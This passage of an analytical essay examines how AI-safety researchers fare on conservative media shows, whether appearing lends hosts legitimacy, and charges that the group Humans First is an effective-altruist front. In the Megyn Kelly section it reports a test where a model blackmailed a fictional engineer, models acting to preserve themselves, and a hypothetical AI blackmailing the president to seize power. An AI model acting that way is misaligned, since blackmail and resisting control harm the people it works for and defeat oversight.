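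Government inspectors could catch a dangerous model before release, and Soares also wants governments to supervise the chips used for training. But an American agency has no authority over a Chinese laboratory. Inspection also assumes that companies will keep building stronger models and that inspectors will recognise the one that is too dangerous, which Soares doubts anyone could do reliably.

National oversight has the advantage that a president can order it and voters can demand it. It also suits an audience that distrusts international agreements. Bannon told viewers to use their own "agency", and Allen sent them to the Humans First website, where they could sign up for a newsletter and find a pledge for candidates to refuse money from AI companies. The letter to Trump that Bannon signed a month later was also a purely national demand.

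Bannon also saw the danger from AI as another reason to bring American forces home, which the guests had not argued. Earlier in the broadcast, he had called the Middle East a "sideshow". He didn't believe Iran's nuclear programme had been an imminent threat, but said that even if it had been, Mythos was "a hundred times more imminent".

### Megyn Kelly and Tristan Harris

Kelly gave Harris most of the second half of her programme on 29 April 2026 and often let him speak for several minutes without interruption. The transcript in StationLM's *James Comey and Violent Threats Against Trump* (2026) therefore shows more of the guest's reasoning than the *War Room* segment does. It also shows that exaggeration sometimes starts with the guest rather than the host.

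Kelly had told viewers that she agreed to the interview only because Harris had "actual real solutions". She had just seen *The AI Doc*, a documentary featuring Harris, and called AI a "monster". But she also said that some people in the film expected AI to save humanity, while others feared that everyone could be dead in five to ten years.

Harris said that he didn't believe AI systems were conscious and that viewers didn't need to settle the question to see that models were acting to preserve themselves. Soon afterwards, Kelly compared the situation to *WarGames*, a 1983 film about a military computer, and said the computer had "a mind of its own". Harris accepted the comparison, perhaps because the film's ending supported his own view. The computer concludes that the only way to win a nuclear war is not to play, and Harris thinks the same about the AI race with China.

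Kelly suggested that a computer might bomb a city because it had decided this was the best way to control the world. Harris said this was "not hypothetical" and described a study in which leading AI models played against each other in simulated wars and used nuclear weapons in 20 of 21 cases. That is a good reason not to let a model make decisions in a war, but the models were choosing moves in a war game that researchers had set up, which is very different from launching a real attack on their own initiative.

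Kelly then played a clip from the documentary. It covered the Anthropic blackmail test that Harris had described to Glenn Beck, in which a model threatened to expose a fictional engineer's affair. Later she escalated this to nuclear blackmail of the president, imagining an AI that destroyed an American city and threatened Trump with the loss of another unless he obeyed. Harris did not object, and agreed that blackmail was one of many ways an AI could take over a presidency.

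Kelly then asked whether anyone could simply unplug the machine or seal off the nuclear controls. Harris answered that Mythos could hack into any computer system. Allen had said more cautiously that Mythos had found flaws in basically every operating system and web browser, which doesn't mean it can break into every computer that runs them. Harris acknowledged that many American nuclear weapons use old, custom-built equipment with no link to the internet. He feared that a modernisation programme would connect them, so by his own account Kelly's scenario depended on a decision that people could still reject.

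He made another mistake when he described how researchers examine a model's internal activity. He quoted a line about people who "deserve to be deceived because they were pigs" and told Kelly that the AI had said it. By his own description, though, the model had not said this to anyone, and the words came from an attempt to print out what certain artificial neurons meant.

Harris then turned from rogue AI to jobs. He argued that subscriptions and advertising could never repay the hundreds of billions of dollars that investors were putting into AI, and that only replacing all human labour could. A government that got most of its income from AI would then, he said, have little reason to spend money on its people, as happens in some countries that depend on oil. He called this the "intelligence curse", a phrase he credited to the writer Luke Drago. Kelly accurately summed up the appeal to employers,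 saying that machines need no maternity leave, holidays or compensation for injuries.

Harris said that only a "tiny handful of soon to be trillionaires" wanted this "anti-human future". The story about a small elite therefore came from Harris himself, not from Kelly. But Harris added that the trillionaires would suffer too if they lost control of AI. Bannon tends to leave out that part of the original warning when he attacks the industry.

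Kelly added her own comparison to COVID. She thought people avoided the subject of AI for much the same reason they no longer wanted to hear about the pandemic, when "we were forced into submission" and couldn't do anything about it. The comparison gave her viewers a familiar grievance, but it fits badly with Harris's call for more rules, because many viewers remember the pandemic as a time when the government made too many.

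Harris first proposed an agreement with China. Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping about two weeks later, and Harris wanted them to agree to restrict open-source models, which anyone can download and run, and to put kill switches in data centres. Kelly asked what viewers should tell their representatives. Harris said viewers should refuse to vote for anyone who took money from Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors. "So we're against Leading the Future PAC," Kelly said, and was pleased to have "specific marching orders". Her summary left out the agreement with China, but it gave viewers something they could act on.

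Harris also encouraged people to cancel ChatGPT and subscribe to Anthropic, which he called "the safer AI company". Earlier in the hour, he had used Anthropic's newest model as his main example of a technology that nobody knows how to control. Soares thinks Anthropic is one of the companies that should stop.

### Oren Cass and the case for stopping

Oren Cass, the founder of American Compass, invited Yudkowsky and Soares onto his podcast to argue with them. According to the description in American Compass' *Is AI Really Going to Kill Us All?*, a "skeptical" Cass pressed them on whether meaningful safeguards are possible, where a realistic boundary between risk and progress might lie, and how to weigh the costs of stopping against the consequences of continuing. The description doesn't include their answers.

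These questions address the weak points in the argument. If safeguards can work, the prediction of extinction fails. The question about a boundary is hard to answer because a ban that spares today's chatbots needs a line that governments can define and inspect. The question about a ban's downsides tests his comparison with an unsafe bridge. A country that stops AI research might lose medicines and economic growth, as well as the kind of convenience a city loses when it closes a bridge.

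None of these questions depends on there being a villain or a conscious machine. A host who wants to dispute a claim needs to state it fairly accurately, or the guest will say the host has answered a different claim. Bannon had less reason to be exact, since he agreed with his guests that the companies were dangerous and wanted viewers to act. The American Conservative was also sympathetic, but its summary of Soares's case stays close to his words and adds nothing about demons or billionaires.

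Even the American Compass description contains one error. It says the two guests claim that "pursuing AI" will end in human extinction, but their claim is about superintelligence. A listener who missed the difference might think they wanted to ban the chatbots people already use.

### Which changes distort the claim?

If something would remove the danger as the host describes it but not as the guest did, the host has changed the guest's claim.

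Carlson's version fails this test. Proof that no AI system was conscious would give his listeners reason to relax, but it would not weaken Soares's argument. The story about transhumanists also fails when a host uses it to explain extinction risk. AI companies could replace every transhumanist with a devout Christian and still not know how to control what they build. Allen's objection to transhumanism is different because he presents it as his own view and says he doubts the extinction claim.

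A host who blames an elite distorts the guest's claim only when he presents the elite as the cause of the technical problem. Bannon's question about who should decide restates Soares's view well, because Soares also thinks that a few companies have no right to take this risk for everyone. Bannon's attack on incompetent "boy geniuses" distorts that view, because it implies that competent ones would be safe. "It taught itself" is a reasonable paraphrase of how training works, as long as nobody adds that the machine wanted to learn.

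National oversight is harder to classify because it changes the guests' remedy but not their description of the danger. Kelly's "marching orders" and Allen's inspectors could both be first steps towards what Soares wants, but neither programme told viewers how far these steps fall short of a global halt. A viewer could share the guests' alarm and still believe, contrary to their argument, that the Department of Energy could handle the problem.

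## Does appearing lend these shows legitimacy?

A guest can unintentionally lend a host credibility, even when the host repeats the guest's argument accurately. Suppose a *War Room* viewer sees a respected AI researcher treat Bannon as a serious interviewer on a subject that most news programmes neglect. The viewer now has a reason to trust Bannon more, and Bannon spends most of his airtime on other subjects, such as elections and immigration. The researcher can correct a mistake about AI on air, but can't control how Bannon uses the extra trust. Meanwhile, people who dislike Bannon learn that AI risk is one of his causes and become less willing to hear about it from anyone.

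The philosopher Levy (2019) gives the best theoretical support for this objection in *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position*, although he mainly discusses invitations from universities and other prestigious hosts. He argues that an invitation is "higher-order evidence", meaning evidence about how far to trust a belief or a speaker. For example, a drunk man who finds the case for flying to Las Vegas compelling has a reason to doubt his own judgement. Likewise, a university that invites a climate sceptic gives people evidence that the sceptic deserves a hearing. Another speaker can refute the sceptic's claims about the climate, but that doesn't remove the evidence the invitation gave.

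In Levy's main examples, a prestigious host gives credibility to a guest. In a reply to a reader, he also described credibility going to the person who asks for the meeting, as when creationists seek debates with well-known scientists so that they can say they have debated them. He wrote that the creationists would welcome a win, but that "taking part is good all by itself". Bannon can gain credibility more easily than the creationists, because he agrees with his AI guests about the companies and they have no reason to argue with him.

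### War Room's record on other subjects

Critics of the show can point to Bannon's statements about QAnon, the conspiracy theory that Trump was secretly fighting a ring of Satan-worshipping child abusers who controlled the government. In October 2020 Bannon called it "the elephant in the room" and told viewers that part of its believers' argument "at least appears directionally to be correct". After QAnon followers joined the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, he called the theory an "FBI psyop". By July he was complaining that the mainstream media used it to smear people.

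These quotations come from *Steve Bannon's War Room podcast is a platform for QAnon* (Horowitz, 2021), a Media Matters article. Horowitz also listed about 50 guests and co-hosts with some connection to QAnon. Some had openly promoted the theory, but others were listed mainly because they had once appeared on a QAnon programme. Horowitz acknowledged that Bannon's show didn't discuss "Q", the anonymous figure at the centre of the theory. The list is therefore weaker evidence than Bannon's own words. It includes Amy Kremer, who appeared on *War Room* on 12 November 2020 and on a QAnon channel the next day, and who later became director of conservative coalitions at Humans First. An AI researcher who appears on *War Room* could end up on a similar list, regardless of what they say there.

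The show's claims about the 2020 election are much better documented. WBUR (2022), a Boston public radio station, quoted Bannon telling listeners on a 6 January episode, "Trump won. And Biden's illegitimate." In *Bannon's "War Room" is the media home of Project 2025* (2023), Knefel called the show a hub of election denial, anti-immigrant bigotry and promises of retribution against disloyal Republicans. Knefel also writes for Media Matters, which opposes Bannon, but Bannon makes the election claims himself on air, so they don't depend on Media Matters' judgement.

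The Nick Fuentes episode is more recent and more ambiguous. Fuentes is a white nationalist who streams his own show, and Tucker Carlson's friendly interview with him in October 2025 divided conservative media. On 18 November Bannon praised how Fuentes had debated the conservative writer Dinesh D'Souza about Israel. According to the transcript in Media Matters' *Steve Bannon and guest both praise Nick Fuentes' rhetorical skills*, Bannon said that Fuentes "took him apart brick by brick" and had clearly studied. Bannon did not endorse white nationalism, but he told viewers that "we're trying to figure out how to play it", which suggests that he saw Fuentes partly as a tactical problem.

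Bannon had also hosted Ryan Neuhaus, a former Heritage Foundation employee who had defended Carlson over the interview. They discussed the cost of living for young people and did not mention the dispute. Media Matters' *Amid right-wing split over Nick Fuentes, Bannon signals affinity* interpreted the booking as indirect support for Carlson. If that is right, Bannon himself uses invitations as Levy describes, to show whom he considers worth hearing.

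Soares and Miller went on *War Room* in September 2025, two months before the remarks about Fuentes, but the material on QAnon and the election was already years old and easy to find. Guests can look up what a host has already said, but the interview stays available whatever the host says later.

### Few critics have addressed the interviews

Public criticism from the left of AI safety researchers for going on *War Room* is hard to find. Salon (2025) covered the show's AI broadcasts, but in June, three months before Soares and Miller appeared. The article quoted Bannon naming Musk, Altman and "Dario" (Dario Amodei of Anthropic) among the "four horsemen of the apocalypse" and citing their own talk of a "Big Bang" in AI. So Bannon was already using the words of AI company heads, who are far better known than any safety researcher, to lend authority to his warnings.

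Academic work on giving Bannon a platform mostly concerns news outlets' decisions to interview him, rather than guests' decisions to appear on his show. Thompson and Sengul, in *The platforming is the point*, use an interview with him as a case study of how news media help to normalise the far right. In an interview like that, the journalist chooses the questions and can challenge the answers. On *War Room* Bannon chooses the questions, and a guest who wants to discuss AI has little opportunity to bring up the election.

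Critics from AI ethics, a field concerned mainly with present harms such as discrimination and surveillance, tend to attack the guests' intellectual background. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026) describes an "AI cult" whose members expect machines to succeed humanity. It draws on work by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who group Rationalism and effective altruism with transhumanism and several related philosophies. *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026), published in *The Nation*, mocks the Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism but judges the movement's excesses far worse than its gloom about AI.

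This may explain why so few people on the left have objected that guests lend these shows legitimacy. The objection assumes that the guest has a good reputation, and someone who thinks Yudkowsky belongs to a cult has little reason to worry that he is making Bannon look respectable. Maréchal's account of billionaires who want to replace human beings is also close to what Joe Allen has been telling *War Room*'s viewers for years, though she would reject most of the politics that goes with it.

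### Laws that Trump would enforce

The most detailed criticism from the left concerns joint campaigning. In March 2026 Spitfire News covered a Humans First meeting in a Manhattan church, where the audience seemed mostly liberal. The article argued that left-wing campaigners who work with Republicans to pass AI laws will have little say in how officials apply them. Trump's administration would probably enforce any federal law, and governors such as Ron DeSantis would enforce state laws.

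Spitfire News gave examples about children and privacy. Humans First supported a Florida bill that would require children to get a parent's permission to have accounts with companion chatbots. Spitfire News wrote that such a law would probably require adults to prove their age with official documents, creating databases that governments could misuse. Nearly everyone at the meeting raised a hand when asked if they were worried about mass surveillance. The article also said that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a sponsor of a federal bill on children's online safety, had strongly implied that the bill's real purpose was to keep material about transgender people away from young people.

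This is a serious argument against any law that gives officials broad discretion, and it applies to some AI safety proposals too. The May 2026 letter that Bannon signed, for instance, asked for government vetting of powerful models. Futrelle recalls that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth mocked Anthropic's "defective altruism" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI without restrictions. An administration on such bad terms with a company could punish it through vetting.

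But the argument concerns which laws to ask for more than which shows to ask on. The sitting president enforces federal law no matter who campaigned for it, so a boycott of *War Room* would leave Trump with the same powers. A better answer would be narrower laws, with published tests and a right of appeal to the courts.

Spitfire News also repeated an older charge from POLITICO that groups such as the Center for AI Safety provide a "smokescreen" for the biggest AI companies. On this view, talk of extinction helps the companies get the policies they want. The groups disputed this to POLITICO. Spitfire News mentioned a theory that the doomsday predictions in Soares and Yudkowsky's book were reverse psychology, meant to persuade the government to let the companies do as they like. It stopped short of saying that "big AI" had fooled everyone, and it welcomed the meeting.

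The charge fits Soares poorly because he wants all of these companies to stop. Humans First asks politicians to refuse money from OpenAI and Anthropic. The charge is stronger against Tristan Harris, who told Megyn Kelly's viewers to cancel ChatGPT and subscribe to Anthropic.

### What the association might cost

Effective altruists and Rationalists have argued more than anyone else about the second half of the objection, the damage to their own cause. In September 2026, when Trump's allies were attacking effective altruism, a commenter on the movement's Forum called MAGA "basically the antithesis of all that Effective Altruism stands for". He said that effective altruists want to extend moral concern to foreigners and animals, while MAGA limits it to "real Americans". He granted that both sides want to stay alive, but found little else they agree on.

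Miller called this "outrageously partisan" and asked whether the commenter had any MAGA friends. The commenter said his mother was a devout fundamentalist Christian who supported Trump, though both are Canadian and had stopped discussing politics with each other. He then limited his criticism to the movement's loudest activists, which excludes most of Trump's voters but still includes Bannon.

Another commenter warned that tying AI safety to Trump, whom he considered corrupt and unpopular, would "alienate reasonable people on the other side" and make people trust and respect the cause less. He thought this was the most important reason not to court Trump. But he was discussing praise and donations, and admitted that perhaps nobody was proposing either. An interview with a host who often contradicts Trump about AI ties the cause to Trump much less closely than praise or donations would.

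On LessWrong a year earlier, dr_s had raised a more practical doubt. He thought the MAGA movement followed Trump personally and had few fixed beliefs, so it could drop its opposition to AI if Trump told it to. He would have trusted the Catholic Church as an ally, because he expected it to be consistent about human dignity. Later events partly support him. Trump called AI risk a hoax in September 2026, and Miller reported that many thousands of influential people were repeating the attacks on effective altruism. But Bannon, Kremer and Steinhauser had already publicly contradicted the White House in their May letter, and Allen debated an ally of the tech right in Dallas that September. The activists at the centre of the campaign have been steadier than dr_s expected, though much of the wider movement has not.

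The Spitfire News article contains a little direct evidence of the drawback, as the campaign had to spend time explaining its allies when it wanted to talk about AI companies. All three organisers who spoke at the Manhattan meeting came from left-wing campaigning. Allen sat in a back corner and didn't speak, though the group's social media accounts featured its MAGA members openly. When the reporter approached him afterwards, her "number one question" was how MAGA could oppose AI while Trump grew close to the industry.

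That trouble came from an organisation Allen had helped to start, and a single interview would probably cause less. The May letter also tied its signatories to Bannon more closely than an interview would have, because they signed the same text and made the same demand. "This letter takes us next level," he told Axios, and the article presented the demand for vetting as a revolt by part of Trump's base. A Democrat who had never thought about model testing could easily have first learned of it there, as one of Bannon's projects.

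### The replies

The guests' simplest reply is that extinction would kill Democrats and Republicans alike. Tegmark told CBS News in October 2025 that arguments about superintelligence used to be "the nerds versus the nerds" and that the criticism had "gone very mainstream". A LessWrong commenter compared the issue to chemical and biological weapons, which Americans of both parties have long opposed. He wanted advocates to work with either party on particular laws while stressing that the issue was nonpartisan.

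This is a good reason to speak to everybody, but not every programme is a neutral place to do it. *War Room* is partisan, and a viewer may remember the setting better than the argument.

Miller's main reply was that Republicans held power. On LessWrong he argued that conservative influencers were the way to counter David Sacks and Marc Andreessen inside Trump's coalition. But access to Bannon doesn't give advocates access to the White House. Axios reported in May 2026 that even officials who supported testing AI models had backed away from the idea that the government should approve them.

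Another commenter answered the question "Do we need to ally with these people?" by citing America's alliance with the Soviet Union in the Second World War. When someone sincerely offers to help save the world, he wrote, "you hold your nose and shake their hand". The comparison also supports the critics, because the alliance did lend legitimacy to a dictator. During the war, Hollywood made *Mission to Moscow*, a film that presented Stalin's show trials as justified. Most people still think the alliance was worth it. A guest who puts the risk of extinction at 50 percent can judge a podcast appearance the same way, but someone who puts it at 1 percent may reasonably decline.

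Guests can also argue that if they refuse, the audience will hear about AI only from others. This is true of *War Room*, where Bannon was comparing AI companies to the horsemen of the apocalypse before any safety researcher is known to have appeared. Without such guests, his viewers would still have heard about demons and Skynet, but they might have missed an account from someone who knows how training works. Allen supplied some of that in April 2026, so they would have missed less than viewers of a show without an editor like him.

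The most direct reply to Levy's argument is that some of the same people also speak to Bannon's opponents. Levy says that the way to weaken higher-order evidence is to explain it differently. If a university invited a speaker only because he was the dean's cousin, the invitation is weak evidence of his expertise. Similarly, if Soares gives much the same interview to Bannon, the anti-Trump Lincoln Project and the liberal *What A Day*, his presence on any of them shows only that he wants to publicise his argument. Someone who knows about all three interviews has little reason to think he approves of Bannon, but most viewers will know about only one.

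This defence works less well for Miller, who openly took a side at NatCon.

### What researchers have tested

The closest experimental evidence is about extremists as guests. *Media Platforming and the Normalisation of Extreme Right Views* (Bolet and Foos, 2025) reports survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in Australia and Britain. Participants listened either to a weather report or to about two minutes of a real interview with a far-right activist, Blair Cottrell in Australia or Tommy Robinson in Britain. Some British participants heard a version in which the journalist challenged Robinson's claims.

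The unchallenged interviews raised agreement with the activists' statements by 3 to 5 percentage points. They also raised listeners' estimates of how many other people agreed, by 2 to 3 points in Australia and 6 in Britain. When the journalist challenged the activists, the effect on agreement disappeared, but listeners' estimates of public support were still 2 points higher.

Bolet and Foos also told some listeners that the recording came from Sky News and others that it came from a YouTube channel. They had expected the established broadcaster to make the activists more persuasive, but the stated source made no measurable difference. This counts against the view that legitimacy comes mainly from the venue. It doesn't refute Levy, who was writing about what people have reason to believe, because Bolet and Foos measured what people actually believed.

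Being interviewed didn't always make the speaker look better. In Britain, where many people already knew Robinson, the share who thought he was not respectable rose from about 45 percent to 60 percent after the unchallenged interview, and to about 67 percent after the challenged one. Few Australians had an opinion of Cottrell beforehand, but afterwards about half found him respectable and roughly a third did not.

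None of this measures whether an expert guest improves an extreme host's standing, which is what the objection claims. Bolet and Foos also collected responses straight after the recording, so they couldn't tell how long the effects lasted. Nobody seems to have tested the objection directly, which would mean showing some people a *War Room* interview with Soares and others an unrelated segment, then asking both groups how much they trust Bannon about elections.

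Without that test, the size of the effect has to be estimated from who is watching. Regular viewers of *War Room* already trust Bannon, and most had probably never heard of Soares. People who admire Soares's work mostly live in places with few Trump voters and are unlikely to start believing that the 2020 election was stolen because he gave an interview. The effect would have to come from people between those groups, such as a conservative who had dismissed Bannon as a crank and now hears that scientists take him seriously.

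Bannon also had much more valuable sources of respectability than a researcher from Berkeley. NPR interviewed him at length in January 2025. Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California and a likely presidential candidate, then hosted him on his own podcast, where Bannon repeated his description of Elon Musk as "a parasitic illegal immigrant", according to The Spectator's *The War Room*.

The clearest documented case of borrowed credibility helped the cause of AI safety more than it helped the host. In its profile of Bannon, Blaze Media told readers that when the Vatican and Silicon Valley's "atheist, polyamorous 'rationalists'" are worried about the same thing, "you know it's a big deal". The writer cited people his readers probably distrusted as evidence that the danger was serious, which is what the guests hoped for. That argument doesn't make Bannon more believable about QAnon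 or voting machines.

The worry that appearing harms the guests' own cause is therefore better supported than the worry that it helps Bannon's other causes. Guests could limit this harm somewhat by saying in one sentence on air that they disagree with the host about other things, which would give viewers another explanation for the visit. After Soares and Yudkowsky appeared, MIRI did nearly the opposite by publicising Bannon's praise of their book, which signalled to its own followers that his opinion is worth having.

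## Is the outreach an infiltration of the right, as some conservatives say?

Few people on the left objected to the interviews, but some conservatives have accused AI safety groups of infiltrating their movement. They say rich donors from effective altruism, most of them liberals, have hired right-wing figures to promote a programme that conservatives would otherwise reject, or fooled them into doing so. They often call this "astroturf", meaning a campaign that looks like a spontaneous movement of ordinary people but that somebody else organises and pays for.

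Most of the specific accusations are about Humans First, the campaign group that Joe Allen left *War Room* to help start, not the broadcasts. But they affect how people see the broadcasts, because Allen had been the guests' main contact at *War Room* and later returned to the show to promote the group.

### "Propaganda money"

David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, made an early and much broader version of the charge in November 2025, when he argued on X that somebody had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025) explained in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has spent years mapping the organisations that warn about AI. Weiss-Blatt listed hundreds of them and traced more than $1 billion of their funding to a few donors. These included the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, and Sam Bankman-Fried,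 the cryptocurrency founder later convicted of fraud. The largest donor by far was Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving.

Sacks called this network the "Doomer Industrial Complex". To show that its "propaganda money" had worked, he cited a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

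The poll is weak evidence that donors turned Americans against AI. The same two figures appear in Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, next to 40 percent for Canada and 36 percent for the Netherlands. If donor spending were the cause, AI should be noticeably more popular in countries with much less of it, but it isn't in Canada or the Netherlands.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, "not the ones the billionaires talk about". The Seismic Foundation's research supports this, since extinction ranked last among the public's worries. If the donors meant to spread fear of extinction, they had had little success. Their money may still have increased other worries, since the video makers in the Frame Fellowship could cover job losses as well as catastrophe.

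There is better evidence that the money reached the press. Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places reporters in newsrooms, had paid the reporter who wrote an NBC News story about OpenAI's legal threats against nonprofits. OpenAI complained to NBC about the funding but not about the reporting.

Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on a technology with great promise and unprecedented risks. Adelstein added that wealthy people taking a risk seriously isn't an argument against the risk. He is right about the logic, since the funding helps to explain why people keep hearing a claim but doesn't show whether the claim is true.

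### How Humans First began

The critics could cite more specific details about Humans First, with named founders and a loan. The fullest history comes from Transformer, a news site about AI.

By May 2025 Allen was summing up his beliefs as "humans first." That year he met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety, and he says they began discussing a new group in the summer. He wanted it to bring in both *War Room* viewers and disaffected liberals. Zhang and his colleague Arunim Agarwal incorporated the group, which became Humans First, in California in January 2026. NBC News reported that the center had "incubated" the group and given it a loan, which the group would repay once it had raised money from individual donors.

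Staff at the center also asked others in AI safety who could lead the conservative half. Brendan Steinhauser, the Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, recommended Amy Kremer, whom he knew as a fellow Tea Party organiser. She had founded several pro-Trump groups and helped get the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, though she took no part in the attack. Steinhauser valued her talent for getting ordinary people to act. She had already met Allen in December, before she joined the group.

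Humans First launched publicly in March 2026 as a nonpartisan group with two "coalitions". Kremer led the right, and Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, led the left. In April the group relaunched as an organisation of conservatives chaired by Kremer. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), she said the joint group had been a great idea in theory, but left and right "operate in completely different ways".

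Transformer argues that the charge that Humans First was secretly left-wing also played a significant role in making the group officially right-wing. The critics included Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen, who both have influence with Trump, and Trump tends to distrust groups that are friendly with Democrats.

Allen left because of the split. He told Transformer that even if nonpartisanship was a pipe dream, he had "never been too shy about hitting the pipe". His departure when the group dropped its liberals counts against the theory that he was there to give them a conservative disguise.

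Its new staff and advisers have long records in Trump's movement. Chris Barron, the spokesman, spoke for Trump's campaign in the media in 2016. Sarah Makin was a senior adviser in the first Trump administration. Cathy Latham, the Texas director, signed papers falsely certifying that Trump had won Georgia in 2020. The left coalition was still becoming a separate organisation in the summer, and McCoy had gone. Transformer noted that the two halves might work much as before, but as separate legal entities.

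### The case for calling it a front

Jordan Schachtel made the infiltration charge at greatest length in *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, published in his newsletter, The Dossier. It describes Humans First as a "censorship vehicle" that effective altruists built and disguised. Schachtel argues that conservatives distrust the movement's Bay Area donors, so the donors needed a group that seemed to come from somewhere else. Allen supplied the link to *War Room*. Schachtel called the movement's policy agenda "a censorship power play dressed up in safety language".

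Schachtel fears that "harmful" will come to mean politically inconvenient, and that no conservatives will be among the people who write and enforce the rules. That is a reasonable fear about any vague law, and left-wing critics of Humans First have a similar one about Trump's officials. But Schachtel did not identify any Humans First proposal that would tell an AI model which opinions it may express. The group's early causes were a Florida bill on companion chatbots for children and a pledge by politicians to refuse AI companies' money. Later it turned to data centres, which a town can refuse without censoring anyone. Its proposal most open to abuse is in its May letter, which asked Trump to have the government vet powerful models.

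Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) later applied the censorship argument to the whole field. The group, which campaigns against online censorship, pointed out that some AI safety experts used to work on "counter-disinformation", including one who had wanted special measures against Trump. It also objected that the head of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had argued for open borders. People's careers and opinions are a fair reason to ask who oversees those who test AI models, but they don't show that a test for dangerous abilities is really a test of political views.

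In May the Washington Examiner asked whether Kremer might be the "witting or unwitting" face of a movement that effective altruists had started. It cited the Bull Moose Project, an America First group, which put the movement's spending at $5.9 billion over six years. That is almost six times Weiss-Blatt's figure, but the two measure different things, because the larger sum covers left-of-centre causes and nonprofit grants as well as lobbying. It is therefore a poor measure of how much anyone spent on changing minds about AI.

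The Bull Moose Project also claimed that the movement had retained half a dozen lobbyists and firms with Republican connections "to provide them cover". This claim is more relevant to the charge of infiltration, but hiring Republicans to talk to Republicans is ordinary practice in Washington. The AI industry similarly hires Democrats. One of the two leaders of Leading the Future, the industry's largest political fund, used to be press secretary to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate.

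The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, went further and said that Humans First "poses as conservative". Berrien's *Fake MAGA?* drew on NBC's reporting that one organiser had come from the Sunrise Movement, a climate campaign, and another had worked to turn out voters for Kamala Harris. The group called itself nonpartisan in March and adopted its "America First" branding in April, but Berrien treated the nonpartisan description as a retreat from that branding. The two organisers NBC reported on date from a period when the group openly had a left wing.

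Berrien's other evidence came from Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog. Thayer noticed that the group's privacy policy named Action Network, a platform that markets itself to progressive campaigns. The mention might be left over from the joint period, or it might mean that people from the left were still running the group's operations, but neither explanation would establish who makes its decisions.

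Some attacks on the group contradict each other. While the Daily Wire was calling its conservatism fake, Nathan Leamer, who helps run Leading the Future's advocacy arm, was mocking Kremer as too extreme. He compared her to the general who led the storming of the Bastille and said no one was better at "storming buildings".

Logan Dobson of Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, claimed that zooming in on a photograph posted by Humans First showed that the protesters in it were AI-generated. Transformer found that this was apparently incorrect. Enlarging a compressed photograph can smear faces in ways that look artificial. Transformer's reporter counted more than 30 people at a Humans First protest in New Jersey, in heavy rain and wildfire smoke.

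### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

In September 2026 critics widened their target from one small group to all of effective altruism. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that drew 173 million views. Several heads of AI companies then called for slower development, and Trump responded by calling the danger a hoax. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that a Defense Department account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, and Sacks revived his phrase about the Doomer Industrial Complex.

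The following week, a memo by one of Trump's outside political advisers circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it for *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "shrimp over families", a reference to its members' interest in animal suffering. The adviser also named Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as one of the people who had built the network, though Amodei has said he is not a member of the movement.

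This picture is partly accurate. Effective altruists fund much of the work on AI safety, and many of them have jobs at the AI companies. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of the movement in which 70 percent of respondents were left-leaning. But the memo also listed abortion and veganism without connecting either to Amodei, and neither affects whether a company can control a superintelligence.

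The campaign does not seem to have reassured the public. Forlini pointed to a Politico poll, taken after the campaign began, in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. There was also a lot of alarming news about AI in those weeks, so the poll doesn't prove that the attacks backfired.

Not everyone on the right joined in. In October, Kyrylenko (2026) objected in *Trump Declares AI Holdouts “THE ENEMY” As Washington Targets Tech Critics* that technological ambitions do not override constitutional rights. She was writing for *The New American*, the magazine of the John Birch Society, which has fought liberals and globalists since the 1950s and is unlikely to be a front for any foundation.

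Later that month, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) repeated the charge in the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student paper. Wang alleged a "premeditated effort" by political funds, charities and researchers to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. Such an effort does exist, and much of it is public. Advocacy groups plan campaigns and try to coordinate what their supporters say and when, which is sinister only if they hide who they are or what they want.

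Williams (2026) made almost the opposite complaint in November, arguing in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement is too close to the AI companies, and too willing to hand the future to AI, to lead the opposition. Schachtel treats the Center for AI Safety as an arm of effective altruism, yet *AI Frontiers*, a publication the center launched, ran this call for effective altruists to step aside.

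### Did the organisers hide their role?

Schachtel complained that Zhang and Agarwal did not advertise their jobs at the Center for AI Safety when they incorporated Humans First, and that the group's website did not name them as founders. This is the best-supported part of the charge, though he overstates it. A group that calls itself grassroots should volunteer that information.

When a reporter from Spitfire News asked at the church meeting in Manhattan in March where the money came from, an organiser answered that the center had incubated the group. Bannon was vaguer on *War Room*, telling viewers that Allen had quietly spent months working with "major players" in AI. Viewers could have guessed from this that Allen had well-connected partners, but not that two employees of an AI safety organisation had done the paperwork.

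Kremer has answered the funding charge several times. She told the Washington Examiner that Moskovitz had not given money to the center for several years, and that the group was already independent when she joined. "We have not taken any money from him," she said. "I don't know who he is." She told Transformer that she had learned what effective altruism was only a couple of months earlier.

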